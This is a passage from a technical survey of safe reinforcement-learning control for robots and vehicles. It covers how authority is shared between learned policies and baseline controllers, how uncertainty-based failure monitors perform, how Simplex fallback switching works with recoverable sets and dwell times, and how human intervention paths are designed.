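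The weak point is $\sigma_b$, because a conventional controller has no natural spread. Rana and colleagues calculate one by adding sensor noise to the controller's inputs, but the result usually fell below a minimum they set by hand, so that minimum largely determines the policies' share. If $\sigma_L$ is 0.5, a $\sigma_b$ of 0.1 gives the policies a share of 0.04, and a $\sigma_b$ of 1 gives them 0.8. In the navigation task, values from 0.5 to 1 worked best. At lower values the baseline dominated and the policies did not learn, while above 1 the policies had too little guidance to learn. On the race track, Cramer and colleagues got stable training with a value of 6, but this kept the share close to 1 and led to many failures.

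Policies can also disagree for harmless reasons. If five policies steer left around an obstacle and five steer right, their commands differ widely even though both routes are safe. Critics that rate both routes highly would still agree.

### Weighting by temporal-difference error

An earlier method takes its warning from the critic's last prediction. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, set the share to

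$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{1+w_t},\qquad w_t = w_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C|\delta_{t-1}|}\right).$$

With $w_{\max} = 7$, the share falls from 1 after a perfect prediction towards 1/8 after a very bad one. It also depends strongly on the constant $C$. After an error of 1, the share is 0.88 with $C = 0.02$ and 0.30 with $C = 0.4$.

The rule uses the previous step's error because the current error depends on a state the plant has not yet reached. Cheng and colleagues assume that consecutive states are similar enough for the delay not to matter. This assumption fails when a car drives onto ice, which is also when the warning is most useful.

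A small error can also come from a critic that has learned nothing. In a task that gives a reward only at the goal, a critic that outputs zero everywhere has no temporal-difference error until the first success, so the rule gives full authority to an untrained policy. Rana and colleagues report another problem, that the error is noisy in practice. In their navigation task, the method kept the policy close to the baseline and improved on it by only 42%, and in the robot-arm task it did not learn at all.

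Part of the trouble may have been that the policy did not observe its share of the command. When Cramer and colleagues added this input to Cheng and colleagues' method, the policy earned more reward on the race track and had fewer failures. The same change helped Bayesian controller fusion less. That method computes a separate share for each component of the command, and Cramer and colleagues had to average these into one number.

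### Why distance between commands is ambiguous

A learned policy can improve on the baseline controller only when its commands differ from the baseline's. Reducing its authority because the two commands are far apart would therefore limit its best proposals along with its worst. In a fast bend, for example, the ideal steering angle may differ more from a cautious baseline's command than a dangerous steering error would on a straight road.

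Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, analyse a method that permits only commands within a radius $R$ of the baseline's and executes the permitted command closest to the proposal. With ordinary straight-line distance, the result is

$$u = u_b + \min\left(1,\frac{R}{\eta}\right)(u_L-u_b),\qquad \eta = \|u_L-u_b\|.$$

When only the two commands are available, the radius is set to $R = \lambda\eta$, which grows in proportion to the distance $\eta$ between them. The formula then reduces to the fixed share $\lambda$, so a proposal keeps the same authority however far away it is. With a fixed radius of 0.5, by contrast, a proposal 0.4 away passes unchanged, while one 2.0 away keeps a quarter of its effect. Using a fixed radius is the same as capping the overall size of a residual.

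Li, Ren and colleagues prove that no fixed value of $\lambda$ avoids the trade-off between consistency and robustness.

#### Setting the radius from value predictions

The trade-off changes if the learned policy also supplies its critic's predictions. Li, Ren and colleagues work with costs, so a positive temporal-difference error means that a step turned out more expensive than predicted. They set

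$$R_t = \max\left(0,\;\eta_t - \frac{\beta}{L_Q}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\delta_s\right).$$

$L_Q$ is the maximum rate at which the predicted cost can change with the command, so dividing by it converts a cost into a distance between commands. The designer chooses $\beta$ to set how strictly the rule responds. If $\beta/L_Q$ is 0.25 and the proposal is a distance of 2 from the baseline's command, an accumulated excess of 6 leaves a radius of 0.5, and an excess of 8 reduces the radius to 0, leaving the learned component no authority.

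While the policy has full authority, most terms in the sum cancel, leaving

$$\text{cost so far} + \text{predicted remaining cost} - \text{cost predicted at the start}.$$

The policy therefore loses authority when the run as a whole looks worse than the critic first predicted. A single gust of wind matters less than under Cheng and colleagues' rule, because good and bad luck largely cancel over many steps.

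Li, Ren and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible expected cost when its value predictions are exact. When the predictions are wrong, the ratio of its cost to the best possible cost exceeds the ratio guaranteed for the baseline by at most a term that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The proof assumes that costs and predictions change at a limited rate, and that the effects of a disturbance die out under the baseline.

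These assumptions allow the critic's predictions to be too pessimistic. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 10 for every remaining step, while the learned policy incurs 5 per step and the baseline would incur 1. The cost of each step is then 5 lower than predicted, so the sum keeps falling and the learned policy keeps full authority, even though its cost is five times the baseline's. The guarantee for wrong predictions therefore seems to need another condition, such as a limit on how much the critic can overestimate costs.

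### Acting where the baseline is uncertain

When the baseline is a learned policy, its uncertainty can determine where corrections are allowed. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned residual to robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations, but only where the imitating policy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a confident policy is also correct. The paper measures uncertainty either as the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the demonstrations or as the variance among an ensemble of imitating policies.

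The threshold decays exponentially to zero during training, so the residual eventually acts everywhere. In simulated manipulation tasks, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including Yuan and colleagues' capped residual. With a constant threshold, the combined policy improved little on the original, and lowering the threshold too fast caused performance drops that were hard to recover from.

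The assumption failed in two kitchen tasks whose demonstrations included undirected movements. The imitating policy could be unable to complete the task even from a state close to the data. The method did not outperform the original policy when it used distance as the measure. Ensemble variance worked better on the same tasks.

### Networks that share an error

Ensemble variance can be low even when the critics are wrong. The critic in the earlier example had never seen the car accelerate towards an obstacle and valued doing so at 14, although the true value was −50. Five critics trained on the same data could give 13.96, 13.98, 14.00, 14.02 and 14.04. Their standard deviation would be 0.028, below CHEQ's lower threshold, so the policy would receive full authority to accelerate.

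Designers can make networks less likely to agree on a wrong answer, but they cannot rule it out. CHEQ trains each critic on a random 80% of the recorded steps, and Rana and colleagues train each policy on separate batches from a shared record. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) notes that shared records make the networks' errors more alike, and that the networks cannot be fully independent if they are to benefit from one another's estimates. Networks that read the same faulty sensor can also agree on a wrong answer, and a baseline that reads that sensor will not correct them.

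Measuring the shared part of the error is difficult too. *Ensemble and Auxiliary Tasks for Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) estimates the average error of an ensemble separately from its variance. The true average error depends on the optimal values, which are unknown, so the paper compares the networks with targets built from their own predictions. This comparison can miss an error that is also in the targets.

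### Thresholds and false alarms

A threshold that rarely causes a false alarm at any single step can still cause one in most successful runs. If each of 100 steps independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs will contain at least one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) therefore calibrates thresholds on complete successful runs. Its system, FIPER, uses two scores to monitor policies trained by imitation. One measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. The other measures whether the policy's sampled commands cluster around clear options, so a choice between left and right does not by itself count as uncertainty.

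FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps. With single-step scores, it flagged most successful runs. Longer windows greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Römer and colleagues also compared ways of combining the scores, averaged over three simulated and two real tasks:

| Alarm condition | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm (fraction of maximum run length) |
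|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Either score high | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for the stricter thresholds, provided new runs resemble the calibration runs. The limit does not apply to the thresholds in the top row, which gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. A comparable limit on missed failures would require examples of failure.

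If 5% of runs were going to fail, only about 12% of alarms would be real, based on the top row. That may be acceptable when an alarm lowers the policy's share for a few seconds, but not when it stops a production line.

Some failures produce no uncertainty, as when a robot confidently repeats a movement that achieves nothing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses separate detectors for erratic behaviour and stalled progress, and warns that raising an alarm whenever either fires can increase false alarms.

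### How well uncertainty predicts failure

FIPER's accuracy averaged 0.78, with successes and failures weighted equally and chance at 0.5. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of pre-trained robot policies, reports 0.794 on nine simulated tasks that the policy completed 30% to 70% of the time. On average, the alarm came 47% of the way through the maximum run length.

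Some of this accuracy may come from waiting. A successful run usually ends at success, whereas a failed run continues until time runs out, so an alarm that goes off late enough catches mostly failures. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing FIPER's scores with a clock. The clock used no sensors, yet it matched or beat FIPER's accuracy on four of the five tasks. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712.

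When Li, Fan and colleagues looked only at runs still in progress after a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER's accuracy on that task fell to 0.533. On the three other tasks with enough data, it ranged from 0.547 to 0.669. FIPER did better on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, where the clock never significantly beat it and was clearly worse on two tasks.

In a further experiment with 816 new runs of another robot policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that the monitors they examined have not been shown to give useful early warning. These monitors watched policies trained by imitation, and the tests scored the alarms without reducing the policies' authority in response. The CHEQ experiments did change the learned policy's share of control during driving, but only in simulation and with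 one baseline.

### Delay and the return of authority

An alarm has to leave enough time for the baseline to act. *LM-X* (2026) measures this lead time on seven real robot tasks, using an alarm that responds to how fast uncertainty rises. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the alarm came on average 1.54 seconds before the failure began, compared with 0.93 seconds for a version without large-scale pre-training. Some alarms may still come too late despite the average, and even 1.54 seconds helps only if the baseline can recover control of the machine in that time.

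Restoring authority also requires a rule. CHEQ uses the same formula to lower the share and to restore it. This can make the share oscillate, because the critics' estimates depend on the current share. For example, if the spread in some state were 0.03 at a share of 0.2 and 0.15 at a share of 1, the share would alternate between 0.2 and 1 at every step. Such rapid alternation can destabilise a plant that either controller would stabilise alone.

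One remedy is to use separate thresholds, for example cutting authority when the spread exceeds 0.15 and restoring it only after the spread has stayed below 0.05 for a second. The wait matters here because the spread falls as soon as the share does. Raising the share slowly would also help. The λ-confident method avoids the problem by never raising the share again, but this means that a policy with only a brief lapse doesn't regain its authority.

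If a policy loses all its authority during training, it may be unable to regain it, because the critics get no new data about its commands and their estimates may continue to differ. CHEQ gives the policy a minimum share of 0.2 so that some data still comes in.

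## Fallback controllers and the rule for switching to them

To avoid failures like those on the race track, a fallback controller has to take over while it can still bring the machine to safety. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), bases its switching rule on this requirement. A decision module chooses between an unverified high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers trust. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

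*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast program that may contain bugs is safe to use if a simple check confirms that its output is sorted, and a slow, verified program sorts the data whenever the check fails. A control command is harder to check because often nobody can say whether it is correct, so the decision module checks whether the trusted controller could still stabilise the plant after the command. The states from which that controller can still keep the plant safe form the recoverable set. If the command leaves the plant in this set, the module executes it, even if it is a poor command.

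Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. It has a complex controller for normal flight and a second one based on the older control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second can stabilise.

### Switching in time to brake

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second, and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². The braking distance is

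$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2\times 5} = 10 \text{ metres}.$$

If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds after the decision, the vehicle travels another metre first, so the fallback needs 11 metres to stop. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, it needs 12.5 metres plus the same extra metre, or 13.5 in total. A rule set at 11 metres switches too late there, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second.

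The module has to predict the state that the proposed command would produce and check that state instead of the current one. At 11.1 metres from the obstacle on a dry road, the vehicle passes a check of its current state. But if the learned policy then accelerates at 3 m/s² for the 0.1 seconds until the next check, the vehicle will be 10.1 metres from the obstacle and need 11.6 metres to stop.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. The paper adds a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for obstacles that protrude between two sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the fallback controller therefore takes over if the learned policy's command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle.

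### Calculating the recoverable set

For most machines, no simple formula gives the recoverable set. Engineers can approximate it in advance, or the decision module can simulate the fallback controller during operation.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, calculated in advance the set of states from which the fallback could recover a real pendulum that a motor balances on a rotating arm. They approximated this set by an ellipsoid, $x^\top P x < 1$, where $x$ contains the angles and speeds of the arm and the pendulum, and chose the matrix $P$ to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. Checking a state took less than half a microsecond. But the true set is rarely an ellipsoid, so a rule of this kind sometimes switches to the fallback earlier than necessary.

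Another option is to simulate the fallback from many starting states in advance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) does this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path, using 11,907 starting states and 100 random paths for each. When the robot started within the retained set, it never strayed more than 0.681 metres. In later tests on a track with sharp corners, the deviation reached 0.936 metres because the random paths had not included such corners. This was still within the limit, but it shows that a set based on samples can miss the worst cases.

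For an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues used a module that checks each proposed insulin dose by simulation during operation. The only safe action against low blood sugar is to stop the insulin pump, but insulin already in the body continues to act. The module therefore predicts the next state under the proposed dose, then simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise. If glucose would fall below 4 millimoles per litre before then, the module rejects the dose. The check is exact for the simulated patient, but a real patient may respond differently. The check also takes longer than evaluating a formula.

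Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, avoid simulation with a barrier certificate, a function $h(x)$ that is negative in every unsafe state. If $h$ is positive when the fallback takes over, it stays positive. The module estimates the value of $h$ one control period ahead from its current value and rates of change, and subtracts the largest possible error $\lambda(u)$. It switches if

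$$\hat h(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0,$$

or if the state is so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not hold.

They tested the rule on a simulated local power grid whose voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. To see how early the rule would act, they used a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the module switched to the fallback after 127.4 steps, and the voltage would have left the safe range after 130.2 steps without it. The difference is about 9 milliseconds, so the rule gave up little of the usable range.

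### Replacing a command or changing it

With complete switching, the executed command is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_L & \text{if } f(s,u_L)\in\mathcal R\\ u_F(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $u_F$ is the fallback's command, $f(s,u_L)$ the predicted next state and $\mathcal R$ the recoverable set. A minimum-change filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the proposal:

$$u = \arg\min_{v}\ \|v-u_L\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(s,v)\in\mathcal R.$$

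The braking example shows how complete switching differs from filtering. The vehicle is 11.5 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 metres per second, its brakes respond at once, and the controller makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. The learned policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s², which would leave too little room to stop. Complete switching would override this and brake at 5 m/s². The filter only reduces the acceleration to 2.4 m/s², after which the vehicle can still just stop in time. This preserves more of the policy's command but uses up the whole margin in one step, so the filter must then brake at the full 5 m/s², with no room for error in the model.

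*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses switching rather than filters for a robot with limited computing power. A filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control period. The problem can be solved quickly if the command enters the plant's equations linearly, but otherwise it is hard to guarantee an answer in time. Filters can also turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which wears out actuators.

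Jäger and colleagues add that the optimisation problem may have no solution when constraints conflict. This can happen when designers define the safe set without checking that some permitted command keeps the plant inside it. With the formula above and an exact model, a solution always exists, because the fallback's command keeps any recoverable state recoverable.

### Neural Simplex

In traditional Simplex designs, the fallback stays in control after a switch unless a person re-enables the controller it replaced, so a single bad command can keep the learned policy from being used for the rest of the mission. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the learned policy automatically and retrains it while the fallback is running.

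For the pancreas and a pendulum on a cart, the module simulates the learned policy for ten steps and returns control to it if no command would trigger another switch. The rover uses a simpler rule, which returns control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, twice the distance at which the policy loses control at top speed. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five steps. The module continues to check every command under both rules, so Phan and colleagues treat the return rule as a matter of performance, not safety.

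While the fallback is in control, the learned policy runs in shadow mode, still proposing commands that the plant does not receive. The retraining program simulates one step for each proposal. If the command would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set, the program records a large penalty (20,000 points for the rover). Otherwise it records the usual reward. It then updates the policy on these records and those from the original training.

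In 10,000 runs with the rover, the module switched to the fallback in 456. These runs provided about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without the fallback from 1,000 starting points and compared it with a policy that had continued its original training for 3 million steps:

| Result in 1,000 runs | Original policy | 71,000 retraining updates | 3 million more steps of original training |
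|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 | 879 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 | 78 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 | 43 |

Retraining was more efficient because it concentrated on the states where the policy had made mistakes. But all these runs used the same obstacles, so the table does not show how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings. The eight remaining failures are a reason to keep the decision module after retraining.

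For the other two tests, Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policies. The pancreas policy triggered the fallback in 250 of its first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. The number of pendulum test runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 976 in 1,000 to none.

#### Two ways to retrain

Shadow mode requires a model that can simulate the learned policy's commands. Damare and colleagues compared it with off-policy retraining, which learns from the commands the fallback executes and their results. They found comparable benefits and preferred off-policy retraining because it needs no simulation. Phan and colleagues had avoided using the fallback's commands because they worried that a policy trained to imitate them would perform worse. Off-policy retraining carries less of this risk because the algorithm learns how well each command worked rather than simply copying it.

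To trigger switches, Damare and colleagues searched 100,000 starting states of each of three grid configurations for ones where a small change made a well-trained policy fail. They found 8, 6 and 5 such states. The policy alone violated the voltage limit from all of them, and the fallback prevented every violation. How much the policy learned from these switches depended on the rule for returning control to it. With a target of at least two steps before another switch, the retrained policy still failed from some of the same states. With a target of three or four, the fallback stayed in control for longer, which provided more training data, and the retrained policy no longer failed from any of them. The policy was tested only on states used in retraining, so it might still fail from new ones.

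### Why switching needs a minimum time

Rapid switching can destabilise a plant even if both controllers are stable. In the earlier example of averaging, $F_b$ replaced the first variable with four times the second and set the second to zero, while $F_L$ did the same with the variables swapped. Either controller alone brings any state to zero in two steps, but alternating between them at every step can multiply a deviation by 16 every two steps, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to 655 in eight steps. This happens because each controller enlarges the deviation in its first step and would remove it in its second, but the switch always comes before the second step.

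The remedy is a minimum dwell time, a period for which a controller must stay in charge. Suppose the fallback reduces a deviation over $\tau$ steps to at most $C\rho^\tau$ times its original size, where $\rho$ is below 1 and $C$ allows for a temporary increase. Suppose also that the learned policy enlarges the deviation by at most a factor $G$ each time it has control. One full cycle then multiplies the deviation by at most $GC\rho^\tau$, which is below 1 if

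$$\tau > \frac{\ln(GC)}{\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

With $C = 4$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $G = 10$, the fallback has to stay in control for at least 17 steps.

A correct check of every command keeps the plant within its limits even without a dwell time. Suppose both variables must stay within 10 and the fallback follows $F_b$. The fallback multiplies the second variable by four, so a state is recoverable only if that variable is at most 2.5. From $(4,0)$, the learned policy would produce $(0,16)$, so the module rejects its command. From $(0.4,0)$, the policy would produce $(0,1.6)$, which is recoverable, so the module allows the command. The fallback would then take the state to $(6.4,0)$ before bringing it to zero. The dwell time prevents such swings from repeating.

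#### What the waiting costs

For their delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues set the dwell time in the 2025 system to 12.45 seconds, the longest time that the fallback had needed to settle in their simulations. They then compared the controllers on a simulated track with right-angled corners, running each one 30 times:

| Controller | Largest deviation (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 1.375 | 0.730 |
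| Fallback | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Both, with switching | 0.708 | 0.492 |

The combination stayed within the 1-metre limit, but it was no faster than the fallback alone and strayed further from the path. At that speed, the robot covered about 6 metres during the dwell time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 or 10 metres long. A switch at one corner therefore kept the fallback in control for most of the way to the next corner. On a gently curving track, the combination drove at almost exactly the same speed as the learned policy.

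A return rule based on the state can avoid unnecessary waiting, because the fallback keeps control only until the state recovers. Nesti and colleagues switch their pendulum to the fallback when $x^\top P x$ reaches 1 and switch back when it falls to 0.1. Because the expression is quadratic, the deviation must shrink to about a third of what it was when the fallback took over. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth.

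### Prediction errors on a real robot

In their 2026 system, Jäger and colleagues prepared two fallback controllers for a wheeled robot, a slow one with a larger recoverable set and a fast one with a smaller set. They calculated each set in advance for different ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per controller. During operation, the module combines the sets for the curvatures ahead. Combining them took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

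They tested the module by reversing the main controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations that they had used to calculate the sets, predicting one control period ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of the path. On the real robot it was not. The table combines their tests of three fallback arrangements on three circular paths:

| Prediction horizon | Interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation (m) |
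|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The equations left out wheel slip, actuator delays and acceleration limits. Predicting further ahead compensated for these omissions by making the module switch earlier. But the researchers found the necessary horizon by experiment, so the proof behind the recoverable sets does not cover it. Even if the 70 interventions at the longest horizon were independent trials, they would be consistent with a failure rate of about 4%.

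All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred when both fallbacks were available. Jäger and colleagues trace them to the module switching directly to the fast fallback. Having a choice of fallbacks can therefore add a new way to fail, although in simulation it let the main controller keep control at larger deviations.

In a final test on an urban track, the main controller was a network trained to imitate a human driver, and the horizon was 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path with about one brief intervention per run. Jäger and colleagues do not report runs of the network alone, so it is unclear how far the robot would have strayed without the fallback.

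This system has no minimum dwell time. The module returns control to the learned policy as soon as the robot enters a small region around the path where the fallback is proven to be stable. That proof does not cover the learned policy, so safety after the return still depends on checking the policy's commands.

### When the fallback fails too

A fault can shrink the recoverable set without changing the decision module. For example, the scalar plant $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ might have the fallback $u = -0.7x$ and an actuator that can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction. The fallback can then reduce any deviation below 2.5, because the actuator can outweigh the plant's growth of 20% per step. If damage changes the plant to $1.6x + u$, the limit falls to 0.83. A module that still uses the old set will classify a deviation of 2 as recoverable, although the fallback can no longer stop it from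 growing.

Designers can allow for such changes by calculating the set for a damaged plant. In the braking example, this means switching at 13.5 metres instead of 11, which reduces performance on every dry road. They can also monitor the plant and recalculate the set when the plant changes, but then safety depends on detecting the change in time.

The fallback also has to survive failures of the software around it. Sha requires that faults in the unverified controller cannot corrupt the trusted one, and that the trusted one always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues meet these conditions by running the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated virtual machines on one chip. If the network's command does not arrive in time, the module switches to the fallback. In 10,000 measurements on the pendulum, the slowest complete exchange took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond period,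 leaving a margin of only 0.02 milliseconds.

Isolating the software does not protect against a sensor error that reaches both controllers. In a second test, Nesti and colleagues used a rover that measures distances with a laser scanner. Its software discards everything above a height of half a metre and reduces the rest to three distances. The neural network, the fallback and the decision module all use these three numbers, so none of them can detect an obstacle that the numbers leave out. If the vehicle in the braking example overestimates distances by even 10%, it starts its emergency stop 10 metres from the obstacle instead of 11 and hits it at about 3 metres per second. A separate sensor for the decision module would reduce this risk.

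Information about the path can also be wrong. Jäger and colleagues estimate the path's curvature from nearby waypoints. Using many waypoints smooths out noise but underestimates sharp bends, so the module may rely on a recoverable set that is too large. Using fewer waypoints captures the bends more closely but causes false alarms.

### Frequent interventions

A fallback that works can still intervene so often that little of the learned policy's advantage remains. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) report in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* that the activation rate of a safety filter in their earlier system reached about 70% on robot arms with many joints. At that rate, the arm's performance reflects the filter as much as the policy. In their new design, the policy adjusts the settings of a conventional controller instead of proposing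 joint torques, which gives the set of permitted outputs a simpler shape.

The intervention rate alone does not show whether a system is safe. On the wheeled robot, the shortest horizon produced the fewest interventions, but more than half of them came too late to prevent a violation. A high rate can mean that the policy is poor, that the recoverable set is too small, or that the plant has changed. Replaying the rejected commands in an accurate simulation can help separate these causes by showing whether the fallback could have recovered if the policy had kept control for longer.

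## Human overrides and control over the limits

A person can also act as the fallback controller. People notice problems that no automatic check covers, but they respond slowly. The vehicle in the earlier braking example stopped within 11 metres under an automatic fallback. It would need 30 metres if a person took two seconds to notice an alarm and brake. A human override therefore suits failures that develop slowly. For faster ones, an automatic controller has to keep the machine safe until the person responds.

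### What an intervention path specifies

Designers have to decide who may intervene, whose command takes priority if two people disagree, and what starts an intervention. An operator can step in on their own judgement, which requires constant attention, or a monitor can alert the operator, which fails if the monitor misses the problem.

The machine still needs a command while the person responds. A robot arm can usually hold still and a car can brake, but an aircraft has to keep flying. As with an automatic fallback, returning control to the learned component needs its own condition. The log should record the time, the trigger, the person who intervened, and both the proposed and the executed commands. Without the proposed commands, nobody can check later whether the intervention was necessary.

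### Separate rules for taking and returning control

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) built most of such a path for a two-armed robot. The robot's policy was learned from demonstrations and plans 100 movements at a time. The operator steers the robot by moving a second pair of arms. While the policy is in control, these arms follow the same commands as the robot's arms, so they are already in the right position when the operator takes over.

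A monitor compares the camera images and the next 40 planned movements with a memory of successful runs. It rejects the plan if the images look too unfamiliar, or if the movements differ too much from those stored with similar images. Tang and Zhi set the thresholds from expert demonstrations that they had kept out of the policy's training:

| | Policy in control | Operator in control |
|---|---|---|
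| Checks per second | 5 | 30 |
| The monitor rejects a plan if either score is in | the worst 5% of expert scores | the worst 30% of expert scores |
| Control changes after | 2 rejections in a row | 2 acceptances in a row |
| Part of the memory searched | Near the current stage of the task | All of it |

The policy has to meet a higher standard to regain control than to keep it, which prevents rapid switching. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps planning in the background so that the monitor can judge its plans. The monitor searches the whole memory because the operator may have completed part of the task. The counter filters out single odd readings, but two acceptances can be a thirtieth of a second apart, so the operator may have almost no time to prepare for the policy to regain control.

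Tang and Zhi tested the handovers on a box-opening task. They moved the box by 5 centimetres in ten runs and left it alone in ten others. The monitor called the operator in all ten disturbed runs, returned control correctly each time and never interrupted an undisturbed run. Two earlier monitors interrupted 80% and 90% of the undisturbed runs. One of them used a single threshold for handovers in both directions, so it could take control away again immediately after returning it.

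Ten runs without a false alarm are consistent with false alarms in a quarter of all runs. A takeover also counted as correct if it came up to three seconds after the robot's grasp failed. That delay does little harm with a box but would be too long for a moving vehicle.

Tang and Zhi also tested whether the monitor detects a robot confidently repeating a useless movement. They lowered an object so that the grasp failed although the images looked normal. The monitor follows the stored runs forward as the task proceeds and calls the operator if it reaches their end. It caught the failure in all ten test runs, compared with three of ten when this tracking was switched off.

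#### Operator workload

Tang and Zhi also used the recorded interventions to retrain the policies. They started with 30 demonstrations for each of seven tasks and compared three ways of adding data, with two rounds of retraining for the methods that used interventions. They then ran each policy 25 times per task without help:

| Data added | Average success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
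| None | 30.9% | None |
| Ten full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Interventions timed by the operator | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Interventions timed by the monitor | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Tang and Zhi attribute the last difference to operators keeping control for too long, which adds training data on situations the policy already handles. Interventions timed by the operator did better on two of the seven tasks, but by only one run in 25 on each.

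The times count only the seconds when the operator was in control. An operator who must stay ready for requests is also occupied between them, so the total workload was higher. For training, the system kept interventions only from successful runs. A safety log should also include failed runs, because they show where help came too late or did not work.

### Training a residual on human corrections

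*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator judge when to intervene but provides a rule. The operator takes over when the robot's movement is likely to cause a failure, damage something or lead to an unrecoverable state, and returns control once the robot is back in a recoverable state.

The baseline is a frozen network trained on 20 demonstrations, and the learned policy adds a residual to its command. During an intervention, the operator's command replaces the sum of the two. The training target for the residual is then

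$$r^* = u_{\text{human}} - u_b.$$

If the baseline would move the arm 2 millimetres to the right and the operator moves it 3 millimetres to the left, the target is a correction of 5 millimetres to the left. Training also lowers the reward for the three steps before an intervention, so the policy learns from the intervention itself as well as from the correction.

Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm. They trained it for 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on the others, repeated each training three times, and measured success from 50 starting positions:

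| Task | Baseline, 20 demonstrations | Imitation, 100 demonstrations | Whole policy trained with interventions | Residual trained with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Inserting a lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

The baseline made the largest difference in the cable tasks, where the robot has to guide a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in. In the lid task, the policy trained without a baseline sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. These runs counted as failures, and the policy would have scored 100% if they had counted as successes.

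In Guo, Dong and colleagues' proof, the baseline's contribution cancels out because the residual network receives the baseline's command as an input. The cable results suggest that the baseline still helped, perhaps because the residual starts at zero and training penalises large corrections.

Recording more demonstrations sometimes took no longer than correcting the robot. For a cable task, recording 100 demonstrations took about 60 minutes, roughly as long as recording 20 and then doing 45 minutes of supervised training. For the peg tasks, 100 demonstrations took only 30 minutes. The content of the corrections also mattered. On the easy peg task, success after 30 minutes was 92% when the reward was not lowered before interventions, but only 20% when the residual was not trained to match the operator's corrections.

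The training penalty makes large corrections less likely but does not cap them, so the operator was the main safeguard during training. The success rates do not measure how much harm the finished policy could do without an operator.

### Asking before a risky action

An operator who supervises every movement saves little work. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) analyses a learner that decides at each step whether to act or to delegate the action to an adviser, usually a person, and observe what the adviser does. The adviser is trusted and the learner needs supervision, the reverse of designs in which a learned policy advises a conventional controller.

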